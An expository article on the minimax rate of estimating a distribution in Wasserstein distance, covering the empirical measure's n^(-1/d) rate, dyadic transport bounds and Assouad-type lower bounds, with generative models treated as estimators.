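# The curse of dimensionality in estimating distributions under Wasserstein distance, and what it means for generative models

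## Estimating a distribution from samples, and measuring the error

Distribution estimation means reconstructing a probability distribution from a finite number of samples. Training a generative model is an example. For an image generator, the training pictures are the samples and the trained model is the reconstruction. The curse of dimensionality is the rapid growth in the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy as the dimension of the data increases. How fast this number grows depends on how we measure the error and what we assume about the distribution. Under the Wasserstein distance, a popular measure of error, it grows exponentially if we assume nothing about the distribution.

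### The sample, the guess and the generator

Write μ for the unknown distribution and d for the number of coordinates of each data point. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so d = 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the whole image is a single point in the cube [0,1]^d, and μ gives a probability to each region of that cube: a high one, if the subject is bedrooms, to regions full of plausible bedrooms, and next to none to regions of television static. Nobody can write μ down. What a researcher has is a sample, n points X_1, …, X_n, each an independent draw from μ. (Pictures scraped from the web are independent draws only roughly, but the theory takes them to be so.)

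The most direct estimate of μ is the empirical distribution, μ_n, which puts probability 1/n on each of the n training points. Sampling from it means picking a training point at random.

An estimator is any rule that turns the n samples into a guessed distribution. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) allows any measurable function of the data, which excludes only pathological rules. The empirical distribution is an estimator, and so is the bell curve with the sample's mean and spread. A rule that ignores the data and always returns the same distribution also counts. *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (Singh and Póczos, 2018) also allows the rule to use random numbers.

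A trained generative model fits the definition. In the scheme that Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) describe in *Wasserstein GAN*, a computer draws a random input Z from a fixed distribution and passes it through a neural network g with weights θ. The outputs g_θ(Z) follow some distribution, their "law", which shifts as the weights shift. Training chooses the weights from the data. So the sample fixes the weights (up to the random numbers used in training), the weights fix the output law, and the whole chain is a function from n samples to a distribution. It makes no difference that nobody can write out a formula for the output's probability density; *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions* (2022) treats a generative adversarial network, or GAN, as an estimator that the generator defines only implicitly. (A GAN trains its generator against a second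 network whose job is to tell generated data from real data.)

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, also estimate a distribution from samples, but less directly. One adds noise to the training data until only noise remains, trains a network to reverse the process, and then runs the reversal from fresh noise. The outputs follow a distribution that depends on the n training samples. In *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) treat this distribution as an estimator and study how its distance from the true distribution depends on n.

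*Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (Park, Moon and Kim, 2026) studies conditional generators, which produce an output for a given input, as an image generator does for a caption. Each such generator induces an estimator, and any estimator can be run as a generator by giving it one extra random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best worst-case error is therefore the same for both tasks, provided the generators are unrestricted and judged only by the distribution of their outputs. The same argument works when there is no input to condition on. A lower bound on the error of every estimator thus applies to every network architecture, including future ones, and restricting the architecture can raise the best achievable error but not lower it.

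### The cost of moving probability

Measuring an estimator's error requires a number for how far the estimate is from the true distribution. In 1781, the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with the least effort. The Wasserstein distance applies this idea to distributions, treating one as the pile and the other as the ditch. A coupling of two distributions μ and ν is a joint distribution γ of a pair (x, y) in which x has distribution μ and y has distribution ν. It works as a transport plan, where γ specifies how much mass moves from each x to each y. A plan may split the mass at one point among several destinations, which Monge's version did not allow and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich later added. Without splitting, no plan could turn a single point mass at 0 into two half-masses at −1 and 1.

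The Wasserstein distance of order p, for p ≥ 1, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p(μ, ν) = min over couplings γ of ( average of ‖x − y‖^p under γ )^(1/p)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between x and y. When p = 1, the formula gives the least average distance the mass must travel. Most of the theory uses this version, W_1.

Take a case on the number line. Let P put probability 1/2 on 0 and 1/2 on 1, and let Q put 1/4 on 0, 1/4 on 1 and 1/2 on 2. One plan for turning P into Q is this:

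| From P, to Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total at source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total at destination | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The row totals reproduce P and the column totals reproduce Q, so the plan is a valid coupling. It leaves a quarter of the mass in place and moves the rest one step, for an average distance of 0.75. A plan that moves mass without regard to where it started, making x and y independent, has an average distance of 1. A third plan leaves half the mass in place, moves a quarter from 1 to 2 and moves a quarter from 0 to 2, which also averages 0.75. The first and third plans tie under W_1 because moving mass two steps counts the same as moving twice as much mass one step. Higher orders penalize long moves more. W_2 squares the distances before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives √0.75 ≈ 0.87 for the first plan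 and √1.25 ≈ 1.12 for the third.

How does one know that no fourth plan beats 0.75? The answer comes from a second description of W_1. A function f is Lipschitz (strictly, 1-Lipschitz) if its value never changes by more than the distance between its inputs, so that f(x) − f(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair. Average that inequality over any shipping plan. The left side becomes the difference between the average of f under one distribution and its average under the other; the right side becomes the cost of the plan. So no Lipschitz function can show a gap in averages larger than the cost of any plan. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that the two sides meet:

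W_1(μ, ν) = max over Lipschitz f of ( average of f under μ − average of f under ν )

For P and Q, the function f(x) = x is enough. Its average is 0.5 under P and 1.25 under Q, a gap of 0.75. The order of the two distributions doesn't matter, because we can replace f with −f. The gap equals the transport cost of the first plan, so W_1 is exactly 0.75.

Most proofs in the subject work by exhibiting a plan, which bounds W_1 from above, or a function, which bounds it from below. The dual form also gives W_1 a practical meaning. If W_1(μ, ν) is at most ε, then the averages of any quantity that varies no faster than distance differ by at most ε between the two distributions. Chewi and colleagues point out that the converse also holds.

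### Why not total variation or KL divergence

Two older measures of difference are far more common in statistics. The total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities μ and ν give to the same event, which is the maximum of |μ(A) − ν(A)| over all sets A. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which underlies maximum likelihood training, is the average under μ of log(μ(x)/ν(x)). It is infinite whenever ν gives probability zero to an event that has positive probability under μ.

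Suppose μ puts all its probability on the point 0 and ν puts all of its probability on the point 0.01. The only possible plan moves everything by 0.01, so W_1 is 0.01. The total variation is 1, its maximum, because μ gives the set {0} probability 1 and ν gives it probability 0. The KL divergence is infinite. If the second point moves from 0.01 to 100, W_1 rises to 100, but the total variation and the KL divergence don't change. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls total variation too crude for such cases. Chewi and colleagues attribute the crudeness to the cost function, since total variation is itself a transport cost whose cost function equals 1 for any move, whatever its length.

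Arjovsky and colleagues give a version closer to images. The true distribution is uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane, and the model's distribution is uniform on the same segment shifted sideways by θ. Then W_1 is |θ|, while total variation is 1 and KL is infinite for every θ except 0. A training procedure that tries to shrink θ by small steps gets useful feedback from W_1 at each step, but total variation and KL don't change until θ is exactly 0.

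The same problem arises with finite collections of images. Suppose μ is continuous, meaning that each individual image has probability 0, and let A be the set of n training images. The empirical distribution gives A probability 1 and μ gives it probability 0, so the total variation distance between them is 1 whether n is 10 or 10 billion. But W_1 between them is finite and goes to zero as n grows.

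Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, prove that for any sequence of estimators, one for each n, some distribution keeps the total variation error above 1/4 at every n. Their construction uses a random number between 0 and 1, written in base three. For each of the infinitely many digit places, a hidden switch determines whether the digit is always 0 or is chosen from 0 and 1 by coin toss. Where the digit is chosen by coin toss, all n samples have a 0 with probability 2^(−n), which makes that place look like one where the digit is always 0. Over infinitely many places this is certain to happen somewhere, so any estimator gets some switch wrong. The event "this digit is 0" has true probability 1 or 1/2 depending on the switch, so getting the switch wrong means a total variation error of at least 1/4. The same mistake adds very little error under W_1 when k is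 large, because changing the k-th digit from 0 to 1 moves a number by only 3^(−k).

An unrestricted distribution is harder to estimate in total variation than in W_1, because the total variation error may not go to zero as the sample grows, while the W_1 error does, though slowly. KL divergence has the same problem as total variation, since a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance.

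Total variation has advantages over W_1 when μ has a density. Devroye and Györfi show that a histogram with suitably shrinking cells then converges to μ in total variation, whatever the density. A total variation error below ε means that the estimate gives every event the right probability to within ε, which a small W_1 error does not guarantee. Total variation also stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the data, whereas W_1 depends on the choice of distance. It changes if brightness is measured on another scale, and the straight-line distance between two arrays of pixels is at best a rough measure of how different two pictures look.

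But image data may well have no density. If the images fill only a lower-dimensional sheet inside the cube, a model's sheet will generally lie slightly off the true one almost everywhere, as in the example of the shifted segments. Oko and colleagues measure error in both total variation and W_1 when a density exists, but only in W_1 when the data lie in a lower-dimensional set. The older remedy was to add enough noise to the model to make the KL divergence finite. Arjovsky and colleagues cite a case where the best noise level was about 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to spoil the images, and remark that researchers leave the noise out of the samples they display.

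### The minimax risk

With a distance in hand, one can ask how well the best estimator does. Carnegie Mellon's *Minimax Theory*, a set of course notes, introduces the standard answer as a way to tell whether one statistical procedure is better than another. For a class 𝒫 of distributions that one regards as possible, the minimax risk at sample size n is

R_n(𝒫) = inf over estimators μ̂ of sup over μ in 𝒫 of E[ W_1( μ̂(X_1, …, X_n), μ ) ]

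The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. An estimator's error depends on the random sample, so the expectation E averages the error over all samples of size n that μ could have produced. The supremum gives the estimator's largest average error over all distributions in 𝒫, and the infimum gives the smallest value that this worst-case error can approach over all estimators. The estimator is chosen first, so the worst-case distribution can depend on it.

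The definition needs the supremum because, without it, a rule that ignores the data can look better than one that uses it. Suppose a rule always returns the uniform distribution on the cube. If the truth is uniform, this rule beats the empirical distribution, as Chewi and colleagues observe, because its error is zero even with a single sample. But if the truth is a point mass at the all-black image, the rule's error is the average distance from a uniformly random image to the black one, and more samples don't reduce it. That distance is about √(d/3), or 64 for d = 12,288, in a cube where no two points are more than 111 apart. The empirical distribution has zero error on the point mass from the first sample, but its error on the uniform distribution is positive for every n.

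For any single known distribution, some estimator has zero error because it always returns that distribution, so comparing estimators at one distribution doesn't show how well they learn from data. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Minimax Theory*, considers averaging the error over many candidate distributions instead of taking the worst. This Bayesian criterion requires a weight for each candidate, and nobody knows how to choose the weights for photographs. Taking the supremum avoids that choice but is pessimistic. A large minimax risk means that some distribution in the class 𝒫 is hard to estimate, and samples from that distribution may look nothing like photographs. The hard distribution may also change with the sample size n, because the supremum is taken separately for each n. How pessimistic the criterion is depends on the size of 𝒫. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the cube, we have assumed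 nothing, and restricting it to a smaller class can lower the risk but never raise it.

### From a rate to a number of samples

Exact formulas for the minimax risk are rare, so statisticians instead study its rate, which is how fast it shrinks as n grows, up to a constant factor. They bound the risk from above by analysing one good estimator, and from below with a separate argument that covers all estimators. An estimator is rate-optimal if its worst-case error matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

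The typical error in estimating the average of a bounded quantity from n draws shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data in any dimension. For W_1 with nothing assumed about μ, the rate for d ≥ 3 is n^(−1/d). If the error is ε = C · n^(−1/d) for some constant C, then n = (C/ε)^d, so halving the error multiplies the required n by 2^d.

| d | Factor on n to halve an error of order n^(−1/2) | Factor on n to halve an error of order n^(−1/d) |
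|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 4 | about 10^30 |
| 12,288 | 4 | about 10^3,699 |

The last column is exact only if the error equals C · n^(−1/d). A rate only bounds the error between two multiples of n^(−1/d) with different constants. Solving for n raises the ratio of those constants to the power d, so the true factor for a single halving can be far from 2^d in either direction. Over many successive halvings, the average factor per halving tends to 2^d. A rate also doesn't specify C, so it doesn't determine the error at any particular n. It does show how little more data helps when d is large. At d = 12,288, going from one image to a billion multiplies n^(−1/d) by 0.998.

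## How fast the empirical distribution approaches the truth

On the unit cube [0,1]^d, the empirical distribution μ_n converges to μ in W_1 whatever μ is, so the question is only how fast. Once d exceeds 2, μ_n approaches μ much more slowly than the n^(-1/2) of a simple average. Chewi and colleagues show that, for every μ on the cube, its expected error E[W_1(μ_n, μ)] is at most a fixed constant times the rate below:

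| Dimension | Rate | A distribution that attains it |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | n^(-1/2) | half the mass at 0, half at 1 |
| d = 2 | √d · (log n / n)^(1/2) | uniform on the square |
| d ≥ 3 | √d · n^(-1/d) | uniform on the cube |

The factor √d is the diameter of the cube, the longest distance any mass could have to travel, so the error can naturally be read as a fraction of that diameter.

R. M. Dudley published the first bounds on these rates in 1969. As *Mean speed of convergence in Wasserstein distance* notes, he used the bounded Lipschitz metric, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. On a cube, this metric and W_1 differ by at most a factor depending on d, so the rate in n is the same. Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Gábor Tusnády found the rate for the uniform distribution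 on the square in 1984. Sharp exponents for every dimension and every order p came only in the 2010s.

### Matching mass one grid at a time

W_1 is at most the average distance that any transport plan moves mass, which on the unit cube is never more than √d. The dyadic partitioning argument improves on this bound with a series of grids. Grid j divides the cube into 2^(dj) cells of side 2^(-j), so two points in the same cell are at most √d · 2^(-j) apart. Each cell splits into 2^d cells of the next grid.

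We choose a finest grid J and start matching mass there. If a cell holds mass 0.05 under μ_n and 0.03 under μ, we match 0.03 inside the cell, over a distance of at most √d · 2^(-J), which leaves a surplus of 0.02. After this step, each cell has at most one of a surplus or a shortage. We then merge the cells into those of grid J−1, where the surplus of one small cell can fill the shortage of a neighbour at a distance of at most √d · 2^(-(J-1)). We carry whatever is still unmatched to grid J−2 and continue until grid 0, a single cell that covers the whole cube, where surplus and shortage balance because both measures have total mass 1.

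For example, let μ be uniform on [0,1], and suppose that of four samples, two fall in the first quarter of the interval, none in the second, and one in each of the last two. The empirical masses of the quarters are then 1/2, 0, 1/4 and 1/4, while μ gives each quarter 1/4. We can match 3/4 of the mass within quarters, moving it a distance of at most 1/4. The remaining 1/4 moves from the first quarter to the second, a distance of at most 1/2 because both lie in the same half. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the empirical distribution and μ is therefore at most 3/16 + 2/16 = 5/16.

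In general, the mass still unmatched after grid i is half the sum of |μ_n(Q) − μ(Q)| over the cells Q of that grid. (Half, because every surplus in one place is a shortage in another.) At most this much mass finds its match on grid i−1, where cells have diameter √d · 2^(-(i-1)). Adding up the grids gives

W_1(μ_n, μ) ≤ √d · [ 2^(-J) + Σ_{i=1..J} 2^(-(i-1)) · ½ · Σ_{Q in grid i} |μ_n(Q) − μ(Q)| ]

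Nothing here is random yet, and the inequality holds for any two distributions on the cube. Sampling enters through the cell counts. Each of the n samples lands in Q with probability μ(Q), so the share μ_n(Q) misses μ(Q) by at most √(μ(Q)/n) on average. Grid i has 2^(di) cells whose probabilities sum to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots of those probabilities is largest when all cells are equally likely, and then it equals √(2^(di)). The expected discrepancy over the whole grid is therefore at most √(2^(di)/n), the square root of the number of cells per sample. Putting this into the bound gives

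E[W_1(μ_n, μ)] ≤ √d · [ 2^(-J) + n^(-1/2) · Σ_{i=1..J} 2^(i(d/2 − 1)) ]

The dimension now decides which grids matter. These are the first terms of the sum:

| d | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 |

In one dimension the terms shrink, and their sum stays below 2.42 however many grids we use. Letting J grow without limit makes the term 2^(-J) vanish, so the error is at most 2.42 · n^(-1/2). Most of the error comes from large scales. For example, if 51% of the samples land in the left half of the interval when 50% should, 1% of the mass has to cross to the other half, and finer irregularities add little to the error.

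In three dimensions or more, the terms grow with each finer grid, so the finest grid contributes the most. Increasing J lowers 2^(-J) but adds a term to the sum that is larger than any before it. The sum and 2^(-J) balance when 2^J is about n^(1/d), giving a grid of about n cells with an average of about one sample per cell. Both are then of order n^(-1/d), the side length of a cell when n equal cells fill the cube. A finer grid would not help, because most of its cells would be empty and their counts would give almost no information about μ.

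### The borderline at two dimensions

At d = 2 every grid adds the same amount, n^(-1/2), and there are about ½ log₂ n grids before the cells run out of samples. The resulting bound, (log n) · n^(-1/2), is too large by a factor of √(log n) because the argument adds up the full distance moved at every scale, as if all the moves pointed the same way. Heuristically, a point that has to go right to correct an imbalance at one scale may have to go left at the next, and k unrelated steps of equal length add up to a distance of about √k, not k.

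Chewi and colleagues present a short proof of the correct rate, due to Sergey Bobkov and Michel Ledoux. It compares the two distributions frequency by frequency instead of cell by cell. For each vector m of whole numbers, the proof takes the average of the wave e^(i⟨m,x⟩) under μ_n and under μ. Then W_1² is at most the sum, over all nonzero m, of the squared difference between the two averages divided by ‖m‖². Each squared difference is at most 1/n on average over random samples. Adding a little Gaussian noise to both distributions suppresses the frequencies above about √n and adds an error of order n^(-1/2). In the plane, the sum of 1/‖m‖² over the remaining frequencies grows like log n. Because the square root is taken after the sum, the bound on W_1 is of order (log n / n)^(1/2).

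For W_1 on the square, this settled a question that Fournier and Guillin (2013) left open in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. Their general theorem has a logarithmic factor, and they did not know whether they could replace it by its square root for every distribution.

The dyadic bounds can also be proved by counting Lipschitz functions. By the dual formula, W_1(μ_n, μ) is the largest error, over all Lipschitz functions, in estimating a function's average from the sample. For one function fixed in advance that error is about n^(-1/2), but the largest error over many functions grows with the number of functions. To count them at precision ε, we cut the cube into cells of diameter about ε/2 and round each function to a multiple of that length on each cell. A Lipschitz function can't change much between neighbouring cells, so once its rounded value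 on one cell is known, only five values are possible on the next. The number of distinguishable functions is thus at most 5 to the power of the number of cells, and its logarithm is of order (4√d/ε)^d. A standard technique called chaining combines these counts over all precisions and gives the same three bounds. The surplus logarithm appears at d = 2 in both proofs because they use the same cells.

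### Why n points cannot imitate a cube

For the uniform distribution, neither μ_n nor any other distribution on n points can improve on the rate in the upper bound, however one chooses the points and their weights. Dudley proved this in 1969, and Chewi and colleagues give a proof that takes only a few lines.

Let μ be uniform on the cube with d ≥ 3, and let ν be any distribution on n points. Cut the cube into 2n equal cells of side (2n)^(-1/d), taking 2n to be a d-th power so that the cells fit. The n points occupy at most n cells, so at least half of the cells are empty. Inside each empty cell, draw a smaller cube with the same centre and with its side shortened by the factor 1 − 2/d. Every location in the smaller cube is at least (2n)^(-1/d)/d from the boundary of the cell, and so at least that far from all n points. The smaller cubes fill a fraction (1 − 2/d)^d of their cells, which is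 at least 1/27 when d ≥ 3. Together they hold at least 1/54 of the mass of μ, and all of that mass has to travel at least that far. Hence

W_1(ν, μ) ≥ (1/54) · (2n)^(-1/d) / d ≥ n^(-1/d) / (108 d)

The bound holds for every sample, but its dependence on d is too weak. Counting balls instead of cells fixes this. If we draw a ball around each of the n points, with the radius chosen so that their volumes add up to 1/2, then at least half of the mass of μ lies outside the balls and must travel farther than the radius. Because a ball of radius 1 has very little volume in high dimension, the radius is at least a constant times √d · n^(-1/d). This matches the upper bound, including the factor √d.

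We can get numbers for the image example by applying the same volume count at every radius. At d = 12,288, a single point at the centre of the cube is at an average distance of about 32 from the uniform distribution. Even a billion points, placed as well as possible, are at an average distance of at least 26.7.

Placing points carefully instead of sampling them at random helps little in high dimension. Points at the centres of a regular grid come within ½√d · n^(-1/d) of the uniform distribution, which is only a constant factor better than a random sample when d ≥ 3. In one dimension the difference is large, with an error of order 1/n for evenly spaced points and n^(-1/2) for a random sample, because random sampling leaves large-scale imbalances that a grid avoids. In high dimension most of the error comes from the gaps between points, which a grid also has.

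Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, obtains a lower bound for distributions other than the uniform, using a limit theorem of Luschgy and Pagès on approximating a distribution by n points drawn from it. Under technical conditions, if μ has a density f, the expected error is at least a constant times n^(-1/d) for large n, even with the best possible weights on the n points. The constant is proportional to the integral of f^(1 − 1/d), which equals a for a uniform distribution on a cube of side a. Confining the density to a small region therefore reduces the error but leaves the exponent unchanged. Smoothness does not change the exponent either, because μ_n puts all its mass on the training points, and only an estimator that spreads mass between them can benefit from smoothness.

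Some distributions are far easier to estimate. If μ is supported on two points, μ_n differs from μ only in the mass at each point, and the error is of order n^(-1/2) in any dimension. Weed and Bach extend this to intermediate cases, where the exponent depends on the dimension of the set the data fill, not on d.

The n-point bound also doesn't apply to an estimator that returns a continuous distribution. However, Singh and Póczos show that without further assumptions, the empirical distribution typically achieves the best worst-case rate of any estimator, continuous or not.

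### How many samples that means

Suppose we want an error of one tenth of the cube's diameter. If we ignore constants, the relative error is n^(-1/d), so we need n = 10^d samples, which is a thousand at d = 3, ten billion at d = 10 and 10^20 at d = 20. But the ignored constant is also raised to the power d when we solve for n, so these counts can be off by many orders of magnitude.

Fournier worked out explicit constants for this reason. His sharpest ones apply when the distance between two points is the largest difference in any single coordinate, which makes the diameter of the cube 1 in every dimension. With that distance, the expected W_1 error is at most 3.72 · n^(-1/3) at d = 3 and 1.82 · n^(-1/9) at d = 9, and the constant approaches 2 as d grows. In the other direction, a volume count like the one above shows that for the uniform distribution the error is at least ½ · d/(d+1) · n^(-1/d).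 The table sets both beside the rough answer:

| d | n for relative error 0.1, constants ignored | The uniform distribution needs at least | Enough for every distribution on the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 53 | 5 × 10^4 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 4 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 4 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^25 |

At d = 20 the upper and lower constants differ only by a factor of about four, but the two sample sizes differ by a factor of almost 10^12. The theory therefore does not determine how many samples a twenty-dimensional problem needs, though even the most favourable column gives 40 trillion for the uniform distribution.

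The expected error is a fair guide to the error of a single sample. Replacing one training point moves a mass of 1/n over a distance of at most √d, so it changes W_1(μ_n, μ) by at most √d/n. The bounded differences inequality then limits the typical fluctuation to order √(d/n). For d ≥ 3 and large n, this is much smaller than the expected error for the uniform distribution, so a sample from that distribution is very unlikely to have an error far below the average.

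### Higher orders and heavy tails

The dyadic plan also works for W_p with p > 1 if we weight each move by the p-th power of its distance and take the p-th root at the end. The rate is still n^(-1/d) when d > 2p. When d < 2p it is n^(-1/(2p)), which is n^(-1/4) for W_2 in dimensions one to three. At d = 2p the argument gives n^(-1/(2p)) with an extra logarithmic factor.

An example from Fournier and Guillin explains the slower rate in low dimension. Put half of the mass on a point a and half on a point b. The sample's split between them is off by about n^(-1/2), and that much mass has to move from a to b. The average of the p-th power of the Wasserstein distance is then of order n^(-1/2), and its p-th root is of order n^(-1/(2p)). The same rate holds for two smooth clumps with a gap between them, so smoothness alone does not guarantee a faster rate. Both n^(-1/(2p)) and n^(-1/d) are rates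 for the worst distribution in the cube. For the uniform distribution, Fournier and Guillin expect n^(-1/d) at every order p once d ≥ 3, because it has no gap.

In high dimension the order hardly matters. Fournier's upper bounds for W_1 and W_2 at d = 100 are both 1.98 · n^(-1/100).

A distribution that isn't confined to a bounded cube can have heavy tails, meaning that it gives appreciable probability to very distant points. Fournier and Guillin handle this by dividing space into shells, each with twice the radius of the one before, and applying the dyadic argument within each shell. They assume that the average of ‖x‖^q is finite for some q > p. For W_1, allowing heavy tails adds an error of order n^(-(1 − 1/q)).

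That term arises because the samples can miss the tail of the distribution. Suppose μ has a density that falls off like ‖x‖^(-(q+d)), so that the average of ‖x‖^r is finite for every r below q. The probability of a sample landing farther than about n^(1/q) from the origin is of order 1/n, so there is a fixed positive chance that none of the n samples lands there. But μ still has mass of order 1/n beyond twice that distance, and moving it back to the samples adds an error of about n^(1/q) · 1/n.

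The tail term falls faster than n^(-1/d) when q exceeds d/(d − 1). At d = 2 this would require a finite moment of order above 2, but at d = 20 any order above 1.053 is enough. Heavy tails therefore slow convergence in W_1 mostly in low dimensions. Image distributions don't have heavy tails, because brightness values are bounded.

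## Why no estimator does better without assumptions

For d ≥ 3, no estimator beats the empirical distribution by more than a constant factor in the worst case over all distributions on the cube. For many distributions, though, an estimator could do better by filling the gaps between the training points, for example by blurring them or fitting a neural network to them.

To prove a lower bound on the error of every estimator, we need a collection of distributions that are far apart in W_1 but produce such similar samples that we can't tell from n draws which distribution they came from. Any estimate is then far from most of the distributions that are still plausible given the sample. A single distribution isn't enough, because an estimator that always returns it has zero error when that distribution is the true one.

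### Two candidates

Let a and b be opposite corners of the cube, a distance √d apart. Let P₊ put probability (1 + α)/2 on a and (1 − α)/2 on b, and let P₋ have the two probabilities swapped. Turning P₊ into P₋ requires moving a mass of α from a to b, so W_1(P₊, P₋) = α√d. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any estimate ν to P₊ and P₋ add up to at least α√d.

Suppose the truth is one of these coins. Many samples could have come from either, and on such a sample the estimator returns the same guess in both cases. Let TV be the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole n-draw sample under the two coins. Then 1 − TV measures how much they overlap. It is the sum, over all possible samples, of the smaller of the sample's two probabilities. On the overlap the two errors add up to at least α√d, which gives

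average of the two expected errors ≥ (α√d / 2) · (1 − TV)

The larger of the two errors is at least the average. This is the two-point method of the statistician Lucien Le Cam.

The bias α has to shrink as n grows, or the sample could be used to tell which coin produced it. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.004, the expected number of draws at a is 5,020 under one coin and 4,980 under the other, a difference smaller than the count's standard deviation of 50. To get a bound for every n, we can use the KL divergence between the coins, which is α · log((1 + α)/(1 − α)), or about 2α². For samples of n independent draws, it is n times as large. Pinsker's inequality, a standard relation between divergences listed in Scarlett's *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, bounds TV by √(KL/2). With α = 0.4/√n, the KL divergence of the whole sample stays below 0.34 and TV below 0.42. Therefore, no estimator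 can guarantee an error below 0.11 · √d · n^(-1/2).

The n^(-1/2) lower bound from two candidates is the right rate for d = 1, but for d ≥ 3 it is far below the empirical distribution's rate of n^(-1/d), and no other pair of candidates does better. If some event's probabilities under the two candidates differ by much more than n^(-1/2), its frequency in the sample shows which candidate is the true one. So two candidates that the sample can't distinguish differ in total variation by at most order n^(-1/2), and the Wasserstein distance between them is at most √d times their total variation. *Lecture-25*, notes from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, explains that two candidates vary only one of the unknown parameters. A bound that grows with the number of parameters needs candidates that vary all of them.

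### Assouad's lemma

Patrice Assouad published a way to do this in 1983. His method encodes m coin flips, instead of one, in a single distribution, and the estimator has to guess all of them. It uses 2^m distributions μ^ω, one for each string ω = (ω_1, …, ω_m) of plus and minus signs, that satisfy two conditions.

1. The error adds up over the signs. For every guess ν, W_1(ν, μ^ω) is at least a sum of m nonnegative costs, one per sign, and the cost of ν when ω_j is plus and its cost when ω_j is minus always add up to at least r.
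2. Each sign is hard to see. If two strings differ in one sign only, the total variation distance between the corresponding distributions of the n-draw sample is at most 1/2.

Then every estimator's expected error, averaged over the 2^m distributions, is at least m · r/4, so its expected error is at least that large for at least one of them.

The proof applies the two-point method m times. For the j-th sign, we group the strings into pairs that differ only in that sign. Within each pair, the average error from the j-th sign is at least (r/2) · (1 − 1/2) = r/4. Summing over the m signs gives the claim. The gain over using two candidates comes from the factor m, since each sign can be as hard to determine as a single sign would be, and the errors add up.

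The blog post *paper a (long time period) : Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (2009) discusses Bin Yu's version of the lemma, which has this additive form. The version in the IISc notes assumes only that W_1(μ^ω, μ^ω′) is at least r times the number of signs in which ω and ω′ differ, but its lower bound is just m · r/8.

### The proof on a grid

Chewi and colleagues use the lemma with one hidden coin per sample to prove that for d ≥ 3 and n ≥ 8, every estimator has an expected error of at least (1/16) · (2n)^(-1/d) for some distribution on the cube.

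We cut the cube into 2n equal cells of side s = (2n)^(-1/d), with centres q_1, …, q_2n, and pair q_j with q_(n+j) for j = 1, …, n. The uniform distribution on the centres puts mass 1/(2n) on each. In each pair, we move a quarter of one centre's mass to the other, so that one has mass 5/(8n) and the other has 3/(8n). The sign ω_j determines which centre in pair j is heavier. This gives 2^n distributions, all of which put total mass 1/n on each pair.

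First, the cost of a wrong sign. Getting one wrong leaves a mass of 1/(4n) on the wrong centre, and every other centre is at least s away. This suggests r = s/(4n), and a Lipschitz function confirms it. Let g_i(x) be a cone of height s/2 centred at q_i, so that g_i(x) = s/2 − ‖x − q_i‖ within distance s/2 of q_i and zero elsewhere. Define

f = Σ_j ω_j · (g_j − g_(n+j))

The cones have slope 1, and their tips are at least s apart, so f is Lipschitz. The j-th term of f has average (s/2) · (5 − 3)/(8n) = s/(8n) under μ^ω and average ω_j · c_j under a guess ν, where c_j depends on ν but not on ω. The gap between the two averages of f is a lower bound on W_1(ν, μ^ω), and it equals the sum over j of s/(8n) − ω_j · c_j. For each j, the values of this difference at ω_j = 1 and ω_j = −1 add up to s/(4n), whatever c_j is. If one of them is negative, we delete the j-th term from f in that case, which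 leaves f Lipschitz and can only raise the total of the two values. So the first condition holds with r = s/(4n).

Second, how well a sign hides. Flipping ω_j changes the masses at two centres only, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

(5/(8n)) · log(5/3) + (3/(8n)) · log(3/5) = (1/(4n)) · log(5/3) ≈ 0.128/n

For n draws this comes to 0.128, whatever n is, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation is at most 0.253, well below the 1/2 that the lemma allows.

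With m = n, the lemma gives n · s/(16n) = s/16, which is the bound of Chewi and colleagues. The constant 1/16 depends on the additive form of the lemma, and the other version would give 1/32.

The construction works because it has as many pairs as samples. For large n, about 37% of the pairs receive no draw and another 37% receive exactly one, which lands on the lighter centre 3/8 of the time. Even the best possible guesses get about 42% of the signs wrong, compared with 50% for blind guessing. With fewer pairs, the cells would be larger, but each pair would receive more draws, so the tilts would have to be smaller to keep the signs hard to guess.

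### The empirical distribution is rate-optimal

The empirical distribution's error is at most a constant times √d · n^(-1/d) for d ≥ 3. This matches the grid bound except for the factor √d, so no estimator can achieve a better exponent than −1/d. The missing factor is easy to restore. The proof uses only the fact that the 2n centres are at least s apart, so any 2n points with pairwise distances of at least ε give a lower bound of ε/16.

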